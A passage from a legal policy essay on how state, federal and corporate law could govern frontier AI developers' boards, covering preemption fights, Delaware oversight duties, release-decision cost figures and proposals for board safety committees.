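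Many governance rules are harder to classify. If California required the full board to review the pathogen tests, the state would call this a safety procedure and the developer would call it an internal affair. New York's cybersecurity regulation requires financial firms licensed by the state, regardless of where they are chartered, to appoint a chief information security officer who reports in writing to the board. New York can present this requirement as a condition of the licence. A Californian rule about boards would likewise probably be legally safer as a condition of a licence to develop or sell frontier models than as a free-standing duty.

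The Constitution's Commerce Clause is also read by courts as barring some state laws that burden trade between states, even where Congress has not acted. This doctrine is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on selling meat from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Almost all of the farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

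This helps California a good deal, because a developer could not defeat the testing law just by showing that it would have to change how it trains models in Texas. But the pork law applied to sales in California, and a rule would be harder to defend if it covered a model that was trained in Texas and never offered to Californians. Most of the justices also kept a test that weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on commerce. The decision helps a law on directors' duties less, because the objection in *CTS* concerns conflicting rules inside one corporation. A law that makes developers publish their test results also faces a challenge under the First Amendment.

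### Securities law and the stock exchanges

Federal securities law applies once a company lists its shares. It can also apply to a private company with more than $10 million in assets if it has at least 2,000 stockholders of record, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. People who received their shares as pay generally do not count toward these thresholds, so a developer can grow very large before the law applies to it.

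The SEC also has limited power over boards. In the 1980s it adopted a rule against listing companies that reduced their existing stockholders' voting rights. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, sued, and in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) a federal appeals court struck the rule down. Congress had authorised the SEC to regulate what companies tell their stockholders and how they collect votes, but not how much voting power each stockholder has. The court feared that the SEC could otherwise take over much of corporate law through listing standards.

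In a similar ruling in December 2024, another federal appeals court voted nine to eight to throw out the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule that made companies disclose the diversity of their boards and explain any shortfall. The SEC could probably still require a listed developer to disclose AI risks that matter to investors, but a rule requiring a board safety committee would be much harder to defend.

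Congress could give the SEC the power it lacks to make stock exchanges require safety committees at listed AI developers. It did something similar after Enron collapsed, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 directed the SEC to make exchanges require independent audit committees at listed companies. A safety committee rule for listed companies would not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model while it is still private.

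### A federal statute or a federal charter

A federal AI statute avoids the argument over home states because Congress can regulate any company in interstate commerce. The most advanced proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill about catastrophic risk. It would apply to any developer that crosses a computing threshold, even one that reincorporated in Nevada, and larger companies would have further duties. The U.S. Attorney General could sue violators, as could state attorneys general who opted in. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would also bind the company's affiliates and successors.

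The bill regulates internal governance only lightly. A large developer would have to adopt internal practices to ensure it follows its own safety framework, and a private one would also have to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The outside auditors would examine whether the developer's senior staff have enough authority. The bill sets no duties for directors or requirements for board composition.

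A federal charter could set both. National banks have had federal charters since the 1860s, and their regulator can examine them and remove directors. Banks can choose a state charter instead, but a federal charter for AI developers would have to be compulsory, because developers with the same choice would go wherever the rules suited them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never became law, is the main model. It would have required every company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. Directors would have had to consider employees, customers and communities as well as stockholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. At a state attorney general's request, a new Commerce Department office could have revoked the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law.

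An AI version could replace the employee directors with safety experts and cover only a handful of companies. A charter of this kind, which Frazier also suggests, would settle whose law governs the board by placing it under federal law.

A charter law would also give the administration of the day great power over a few companies, which recent events make a serious objection. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during a national security scandal. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him within days after pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance, who had no legal power over it. An official who could revoke a developer's charter would have far more leverage, and might use it to protect a reckless chief executive as easily as to remove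 one. Revocation is also so drastic that an agency might never dare to use it, so a workable charter law would need smaller penalties as well.

### The contest over preemption

Congress can also stop the states from acting. In 2025 a House budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this clause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

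Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a narrower version in June 2026. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, released for comment but not introduced as a bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would have overridden state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and the override would have ended after three years.

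The line between developing a model and deploying it is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a developer to change how it trains or tests its model before release. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, warning that the industry would use it to challenge state laws in court.

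Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with a different preemption clause. The clause, which has no expiry date, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

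Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relied largely on reporting by Politico, the draft would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent and very large risk, and it would override certain state laws, including some in California. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

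Supporters of preemption say that one national standard would spare companies fifty sets of rules. At a December panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. That argument is weak for frontier safety laws, which put their heaviest duties on a few very rich companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that states should be free to experiment but that catastrophic risks crossing state lines were a federal matter. In saying so, he accepted much of the argument for the FRONTIER Act.

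Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law on its own authority. The order is consistent with that view, since it does not declare any state law void.

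Pressure from companies and the federal government can weaken or stop state legislation even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one before any court had decided the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The White House wrote to a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

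### Whether preemption would reach corporation law

Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act would displace Delaware's ordinary corporation law, including the fiduciary duties that apply to directors of every kind of company. The June draft preserved laws of general applicability and common law remedies, and the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The effect of Anthropic's clause on corporation law is uncertain because CNA's report does not give its wording.

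Those exceptions would not cover a new state law written specifically for AI developers, and whether the ban applied would depend on what the law required. Under the June draft, a developer could have argued that a law requiring the board to approve each training run specifically regulated the development of a model. The ban would have been less likely to cover a rule on how many directors must be independent.

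The FRONTIER Act leaves more room. A duty on directors to weigh public safety is not a rule about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It also falls on individuals, whereas the bill defines an AI developer as an entity. A requirement for a board safety committee would probably survive because it isn't a rule about those subjects either. So would a requirement for internal audits, because the clause covers only checks by someone other than the developer. A right for directors to see unedited test reports would probably survive too, although a developer might argue that a director is an "other person" to whom it is disclosing information.

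A state could not require outside safety audits or a public safety framework. Delaware probably could not make a developer report on catastrophic risk to its own stockholders either, because the clause covers disclosure to any person and does not exempt corporation law. The audit clause also covers state requirements for certification, registration or other approval as a condition of developing a model. That might stop California from attaching board rules to a licence, as New York does for financial firms.

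The July text would therefore take away the rules that California can most safely impose, such as a requirement to publish a safety framework, and leave it with rules about directors and boards, where the internal affairs doctrine is strongest. Delaware could still regulate directors and boards, but it has the least reason to. If Congress passed this text without adding governance rules, the country would probably have national rules on disclosure and audits, and boards' duties would probably stay much as they are now.

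### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections have made that outcome less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text as of November 29. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

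The original bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new majority can pass it in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any federal law in the next two years will probably need Republican votes and President Trump's signature, and Republicans and the industry are most likely to ask for preemption in return.

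A federal floor would protect most state governance laws, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is easy to compare with a three-day one, but it is harder to compare a federal audit with a state rule that puts two safety experts on the board. ARI's proposal that compliance with the federal law should satisfy only state requirements that are equivalent or less demanding raises the same difficulty. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that the federal law does not affect state rules on directors' duties or board composition.

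States may act before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, and Fiefia, a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. A state that wants both disclosure and board rules can put them in separate parts of the statute and provide that each stands if a court strikes down the other. The board rules would then remain in force if a federal transparency law preempted the disclosure duties, as would the disclosure duties if an internal affairs challenge to the board rules succeeded.

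## Writing duties for directors and officers

A state that regulates boards directly will probably begin with directors' duties. Delaware judges have already developed a duty close to what many reformers want. This oversight duty requires directors to set up a way of hearing about the company's central risks and to respond to warnings. Stockholders have used it against boards that were not told about contaminated ice cream or did little about a faulty aircraft. It would not help them against an AI developer's board that read its testers' report on pathogen risks, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model anyway.

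### The oversight cases

Caremark was a health care company that paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them referred patients to it. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. According to a 1994 indictment, one Minneapolis doctor had received over $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark sold. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to governments, insurers and others. The day after the indictment, stockholders had begun suing the directors on the company's behalf to recover its losses.

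Allen (1996), the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, thought the claims "extremely weak". The board had an ethics committee and an internal audit plan, and experts had told it that the contracts were lawful, if contestable. Allen approved a settlement that gave the stockholders a new compliance committee and no money. In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Allen, however, read this narrowly and concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate reporting system, though only a "sustained or systematic failure" would make them liable.

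The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports on it. But the court held that directors act in bad faith, and so breach the duty of loyalty, if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore the one they have. Exculpation clauses therefore do not protect directors from these claims.

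Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce. A stockholder obtained board minutes and based a complaint on them. Management had received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the minutes recorded no discussion of any of them. Sanitation came up once in 2014, when an executive told the board that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it.

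The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) rejected this defence for the Delaware Supreme Court. Following some food regulations showed that management was doing something about safety, but not that the board had its own system for monitoring it. Food safety was "mission critical" to a company with one product, and a board that made no effort to monitor it could be acting in bad faith. The court let the case proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

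In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to Meson, a corporate lawyer, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The stockholders could therefore sue over both the lack of a system for overseeing safety and the failure to respond to a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. None of it went to the victims' families, because a derivative suit recovers the company's losses.

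The McDonald's litigation extended the duty to officers. Stockholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers must gather information about the areas they run and report serious warnings upwards. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* adds that they may have to report an especially "egregious red flag" from outside their area. At an AI developer, the duty would cover a head of testing who kept the pathogen results from the board. The claims against Fairhurst still failed within weeks, because the court found that the directors had responded to the harassment problem and could therefore decide whether the company should sue him.

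In most derivative suits, a stockholder must ask the board to sue unless at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. In the Blue Bell case, the claim against two executives depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could be impartial. He had started as assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court thought Rankin could be impartial because he had once voted against the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, which gave the plaintiff the eighth director he needed to sue without asking the board. He also needed the board's minutes, and since 2025 Delaware has given stockholders less access to company records.

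### Why directors may take a lawful risk

The Blue Bell directors faced possible liability because they had not tried to find out about the danger. If they had received the test results every month, discussed them and chosen a cheap cleaning plan that failed, the stockholders would probably have lost their lawsuit, unless the directors knew they were breaking food safety law.

The business judgment rule explains the difference. According to Allen, a judge may think a decision "stupid" or "egregious" and still have no grounds to hold directors liable if they followed a rational process or acted in good faith. He thought that judges and juries were badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that stockholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors. A demanding test for liability also makes it easier to find qualified people to serve.

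Courts have applied this reasoning even to very large losses. They dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and against General Motors' directors after defects killed customers. Both companies had systems for reporting risk. A similar suit against SolarWinds' directors failed after hackers used the company's software updates to get into its customers' networks, including those of federal agencies. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* concludes that failing to monitor a pure business risk does not make directors liable in Delaware, unless they disregard warnings in bad faith or the company breaks the law.

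This distinction makes sense if the duty exists for stockholders, who invest so that directors will take risks with their money. Stockholders can accept lawful risks, but they cannot authorise the company to break the law. Danger to people outside the company matters under this duty mainly because it might hurt the company or because a statute forbids it.

Safety is plausibly a mission-critical risk for an AI developer, although, as Stanford Law School notes, no court has yet said so. California's SB 53 strengthens the case by requiring large developers to implement the safety frameworks they publish. If a board never asked whether its company was doing so, it would look much like Blue Bell's. Directors who checked, found that the framework allowed the release and went ahead would be fairly safe from liability.

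The rule also protects cautious boards. In 2026 the Delaware courts upheld a decision by three directors of a family-owned supermarket company to dismiss its chief executive. He ran the business well but had long resisted the board's oversight, and the directors concluded in good faith that his resistance threatened the company.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose the developer with the pathogen problem would lose $300 million by waiting for its engineers to finish the fix, which would remove the danger. Releasing the model now would carry a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The company would bear only $5 billion of that, because it would run out of money or because many victims could not prove what caused their losses.

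| | The company alone | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected cost of release | 1% of $5 billion = $50 million | 1% of $50 billion = $500 million |
| Better choice | Release, by $250 million | Delay, by $200 million |
| Chance of disaster at which the choices break even | 6% | 0.6% |

The other $450 million of expected harm falls on people outside the company. If the chance of disaster is between 0.6% and 6%, a board that counts only the company's costs will release the model, while a board that counts everyone's costs will wait.

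Liability could close this gap, but at a 1% risk, waiting would become the cheaper choice only if the company had to bear at least 60% of the harm. The law sometimes reduces a company's share instead. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators pay after an accident without limiting the damage.

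The figures are simpler than any real decision. Some of the $300 million might go to a rival, so society would lose less than the company. Customers might also lose something by waiting, which would increase society's loss. The 1% is the least reliable figure, since there is no record of past pandemics caused by AI from which to calculate it.

A legislature could respond with any of the options in the table below, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. It could add the last option to any of the others.

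| Option | To whom the duty runs | Who can sue | What the business judgment rule still protects | The example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to weigh safety | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, as now | Any informed choice made in good faith | The board may release or delay |
| Duty to balance | The corporation and its stockholders; outsiders have no claim | Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold | Any informed, disinterested choice that some sensible person would approve | The board may release or delay |
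| Statutory oversight duty | The corporation, the state or both, as the statute provides | The attorney general if the statute allows it, and stockholders | The final choice, but not a skipped step | The board may release or delay after seeing the figures and voting |
| Duty to put public safety first | The public | The attorney general or a regulator | Honest and reasonable estimates of the risk | The board must delay |
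| No exculpation for safety breaches | Usually the corporation and its stockholders | Whoever can enforce the underlying duty | The choice, unless directors were grossly negligent | The board may release or delay, but careless directors may have to pay |

### Permission and balancing

More than half the states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers and communities as well as stockholders. Many date from the takeover battles of the 1980s. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations, but the business judgment rule gives its directors much of the same freedom. In the example, a board that delayed could justify its decision by saying that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, and a court would be unlikely to check whether the numbers supported the delay.

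Permission to consider the public matters more for directors who are frank about their reasons. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The site's controlling stockholders, who were also directors, had adopted the defence to protect its community-minded culture, and they openly rejected maximising profit. An AI developer's minutes might record that delay would cost stockholders a net $250 million and that the directors chose it for the public's sake. A constituency statute would protect that decision, but it would equally protect directors who never considered the public.

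A duty to balance requires directors to consider harm to others. Section 365 of the Delaware Code imposes this duty on the directors of public benefit corporations but leaves them wide discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the example, they would weigh $250 million for stockholders against $450 million of expected harm to others. The statute does not specify how much weight to give either, and a sensible person might approve a release because they thought the 1% estimate was probably too high.

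Under Section 365, owning stock also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in shares could therefore vote for the release as a disinterested director. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so an exculpation clause covers the failure. Until 2020, a company had to write this rule about disloyalty and bad faith into its charter, but it is now the default.

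In a private developer, most stockholders who can meet section 367's 2% threshold for suing are founders and large investors, who would gain from the release. A pension fund worried about pandemics that held $500 million of stock in a $100 billion developer, a 0.5% stake, could not sue on its own until the company listed its shares.

A legislature could strengthen the duty by giving the attorney general standing to sue, lowering the threshold for private companies and treating a deliberate failure to balance as disloyalty. None of this would require developers to become public benefit corporations. Even under the stronger duty, the directors in the example could lawfully release the model if they had honestly weighed the harm.

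### A list of what the board must see and approve

A statutory oversight duty would replace the general demand for a reporting system with specific requirements. For instance, before a release the board might have to receive the testers' report in their own words, any written dissent from staff, and an estimate of the harm to outsiders and the company's share of it. It might also have to approve the safety framework and every change to it, hear about serious incidents within days, and take a recorded vote on any model that its testers considered dangerous.

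Such a statute would fix two weaknesses of the judge-made duty. A court would not have to decide whether AI safety was mission critical, because the statute would settle that. A plaintiff could also show that the board had skipped a step without having to infer bad faith from silence in the minutes. A public official could ask for the report and the record of the vote, and the business judgment rule would not excuse the board if they were missing. Directors who knowingly ignored the list would also breach their duty of loyalty, so stockholders could sue them under existing law.

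The European Union has already imposed a duty of this kind for cybersecurity. Article 20 of its NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires the management bodies of companies in sectors such as energy, banking, health care and cloud computing to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must make it possible to hold these bodies liable if the company breaks the rules. Article 21 sets out what the measures must cover, including incident handling, backups and supplier security. Members of management bodies must also be trained to assess the risks, and American drafters could easily copy this requirement.

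A directive takes effect through national laws, so the details vary by country. Germany's law, in force since December 2025, makes managers who breach these duties liable to their own company under ordinary company law. The claim for a breach can therefore belong to the company even when the duty is meant to protect the public. It is too early to know whether Article 20 has made anyone safer. Member states had to write the directive into law by October 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

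The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, explain that it does not regulate boards directly, although directors must authorise and supervise the procedures it requires of companies. They worry that paperwork may replace judgment. A board safety list carries the same risk, because a chief executive could send the directors 900 pages the night before the vote and still satisfy every item. The statute should therefore set a minimum reading time and require a short summary by the testers.

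In the example, the directors would see the $500 million estimate next to the $50 million one and could still vote for release. If the disaster then happened, victims suing the company could use the record to show that it knew about the danger and went ahead. More of them might win, and the company's expected share of the harm would rise above a tenth. Directors who foresaw this might become more careful or press staff for lower estimates.

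### A duty to put public safety first

Only a duty that ranks public safety above returns would require the board to delay. OpenAI's for-profit company already has a version of such a duty. Under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

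A statute that ranked safety first without limit would, read literally, forbid every release, because every release carries some risk and another month of testing would nearly always reduce it. A workable version would forbid directors to approve a release that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and would require them to count all of the harm, no matter who bore it. The board in the example would have to wait if the risk were 1%, but could go ahead if it were 0.5%, when the expected harm would be $250 million.

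The legal outcome would then depend on whether the risk was 1% or 0.5%, and a court would probably decide this after a disaster, when almost any low estimate looks careless. The business judgment rule exists largely to prevent such reviews. A legislature could keep part of the rule's protection for directors whose estimate was honest and within the range that independent experts gave at the time.

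In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon addressed a similar problem in banking. They argued that maximising the share price is a poor guide for a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy. Most shareholders in large listed banks also own shares in many other companies, so a risk that is good for the bank can still hurt them. These shareholders would therefore benefit from stricter liability for directors and officers who take such risks.

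In the example, this argument can give stockholders a reason to oppose the release. The release is worth $250 million to the developer but costs others $450 million. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company in the market, including the developer, would lose money if more than about 56% of that outside harm fell on other companies in the portfolio. The argument fits a listed developer better than a private one, where founders and employees may have most of their wealth in a single company. It also leaves out deaths, except for their effect on profits.

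Steven Schwarcz, a professor at Duke, relied less on stockholders' interests. In *Misalignment* (2016), he observed that a systemically important firm can take a risk that is worthwhile for its investors but harmful on balance to the public, as in the release example. Aligning managers more closely with investors does not help in that case. He proposed a "public governance duty" that would require managers of such firms to also consider the harm to the public. Because investors may gain from a breach, he looked mainly to the government to enforce the duty.

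The usual objection, which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), is that directors who must serve two groups are accountable to neither. A chief executive told to serve both stockholders and the community can justify nearly any decision by citing the interests of whichever group suits it. For example, managers whose product was late for ordinary reasons could tell stockholders that they were protecting the public, while managers who wanted to release it could tell the public that they had to consider the stockholders.

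This is a good argument against a vague duty to balance interests, particularly one that hardly anyone can enforce. It is weaker against a duty to give the board a specific report, because anyone can check whether the directors received it. It is also weaker against a duty that puts safety first only when the possible harm is severe, because directors then know which interest prevails. Such a duty still needs someone who can judge the estimate of harm. A state with no agency that can do this would probably do better to impose the list of board duties and leave the prohibition on dangerous releases to a product rule.

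### Removing exculpation

In 1986, Delaware began allowing the exculpation clauses that would probably spare the directors on the ten-minute call, after its Supreme Court had alarmed directors with *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a meeting of about two hours without reading the agreement. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* says exculpation of directors has since become "ubiquitous". Delaware did not allow exculpation of officers until August 2022, as *Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023) recounts, even though the Delaware Supreme Court had confirmed in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors.

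The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lists breaches that a charter cannot excuse. A legislature could add others, such as grossly negligent approval of a dangerous model and grossly negligent failure to follow the board's safety procedures. Nearly every large company already has an exculpation clause, so the amendment should say that it overrides existing charters for anything directors do after it takes effect. Otherwise companies might argue that the old clauses still apply.

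This change would have a limited effect in the example. Directors who had read the report and questioned the testers would not be grossly negligent, so they could release the model without fear of damages. Careless directors could owe the company its $5 billion loss, though hardly any could pay it. They would not owe the other $45 billion, and the victims would receive nothing directly. The threat of liability might also deter good candidates from joining the board, or lead directors to delay every model regardless of risk. A cap tied to the director's pay would reduce these effects, and insurance or indemnification by the company could remove most of the threat.

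Removing exculpation is therefore most useful alongside a list of specific steps. Directors would then know what they had to do to avoid liability, and would have a personal reason to do it. This combination is a good remedy for a board that is ignorant of the danger, but if a board understands the danger and wants to release the model anyway, the law would need either a duty that puts public safety first or a rule on the product itself.

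### Other duties with similar names

In September 2026 senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, but it would have applied to companies and not to their directors. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report based on accounts from a Senate aide and a lobbyist, said the measure would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and said the measure was unlikely to become law. Congress had not passed it by early December.

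Two opinions by Judge Learned Hand show how much the two kinds of care differ. In *Barnes v. Andrews* (1924), he excused a director who had paid little attention to a failing company, partly because directors do not guarantee good judgment. In 1932, he held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but Kierans and colleagues explain that common practice was no defence when a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

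A company-level duty of care can therefore cover the harm to outsiders that directors' duties mostly exclude. In the release example, precautions costing $300 million would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so a court or an official could find the release unreasonable even if the directors had followed a perfect process. The duty of loyalty would also forbid directors to let the company knowingly violate this duty of care, as it would with any product rule.

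Some proposals would also create a duty of loyalty to the users of AI agents. *Stanford HAI Proposes Fiduciary Duty for AI Agent Developers* (Nair, 2026) describes an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which proposes making companies that develop agents fiduciaries for their users, starting with health care and finance. For example, a company whose agent helped someone choose a loan could not secretly steer that person towards a lender that paid it a commission. The company would owe this duty to its customer within the task the customer had delegated. The duty would not protect a stranger harmed by a pathogen, and might conflict with that stranger's safety if the customer wanted to make the pathogen.

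## Requiring independent directors and a board safety committee

A law can require directors to read the testers' report before voting on a release, but the vote may still be a formality if every director would gain from the launch or none can understand the report. So legislators can also regulate who sits on the board. The usual proposal is a committee of independent directors who specialise in safety.

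### Fan and Nguyen's proposal

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporation laws to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts on AI safety from universities, AI labs and the private sector. With help from in-house and outside experts, they would keep up with AI's risks and benefits to the corporation, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. They would also create an oversight structure to hold managers to the framework. The National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of researchers who want to be candidates.

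The case for the committee rests largely on what happened at OpenAI. In 2023 the company created a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and several other safety staff left around the same time. Fan and Nguyen conclude that OpenAI's unusual corporate structure was not working and that a more conventional board with a safety committee would do better. With such a committee, unhappy researchers could at least have taken their complaints to directors.

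But even if all three of those directors opposed releasing the model that helps novices make pathogens, the other directors could outvote them. The committee might not even oppose the release, because the proposal is about risks to the corporation and describes safety as a board priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". On the figures used earlier, shareholders would do better if the company released the model, at an expected cost of $50 million, than if it delayed, at a cost of $300 million.

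The proposal also has no size threshold. A startup that builds a scheduling app on someone else's model and has a three-person board would need three safety experts as directors. If the law covered only the five to ten frontier developers, 15 to 30 experts would be enough.

The candidate list would belong to a trade association whose members have invested in the companies. Researchers would nominate themselves, so the association would not choose the directors, but it would control who could join the list and stay on it. A university or state agency could keep the list at no greater cost. Recruiting directors from AI labs also raises problems, because a rival's employee has a conflict of interest and federal antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors.

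Fan and Nguyen also misdescribe the federal rules they offer as a precedent. They write that Item 407 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a majority of independent directors and three standing committees, but Item 407 is a disclosure rule. Under the text quoted in the article's own footnote, companies must "state whether or not" they have such committees, and a company may answer that it does not. A company without a financial expert on its audit committee must also say so and explain why.

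The requirements come from the stock exchanges' listing rules and, for audit committees, from the SEC's Rule 10A-3, which Congress ordered in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An exchange enforces them by threatening to delist the company, which doesn't work on a private startup. The federal rules show that mandatory committees are workable, but a state would need its own means of enforcement. Rule 10A-3 is still a useful model for a drafter because it gives the audit committee the power to hire and oversee the outside auditor, receive complaints about the accounts and engage its own advisers at the company's expense.

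### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised to have a board safety committee, though no law required one, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

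The Accord describes four layers of controls: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Each company should designate this committee to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor. The committee should also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains. It would have a stronger role than Fan and Nguyen's committee, which would mainly advise, but the detailed press accounts mention no deadline, no test of independence and no power to stop a release.

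Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The text allows that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports. Having promised to have a committee, those companies would find it hard to call a law requiring one unreasonable.

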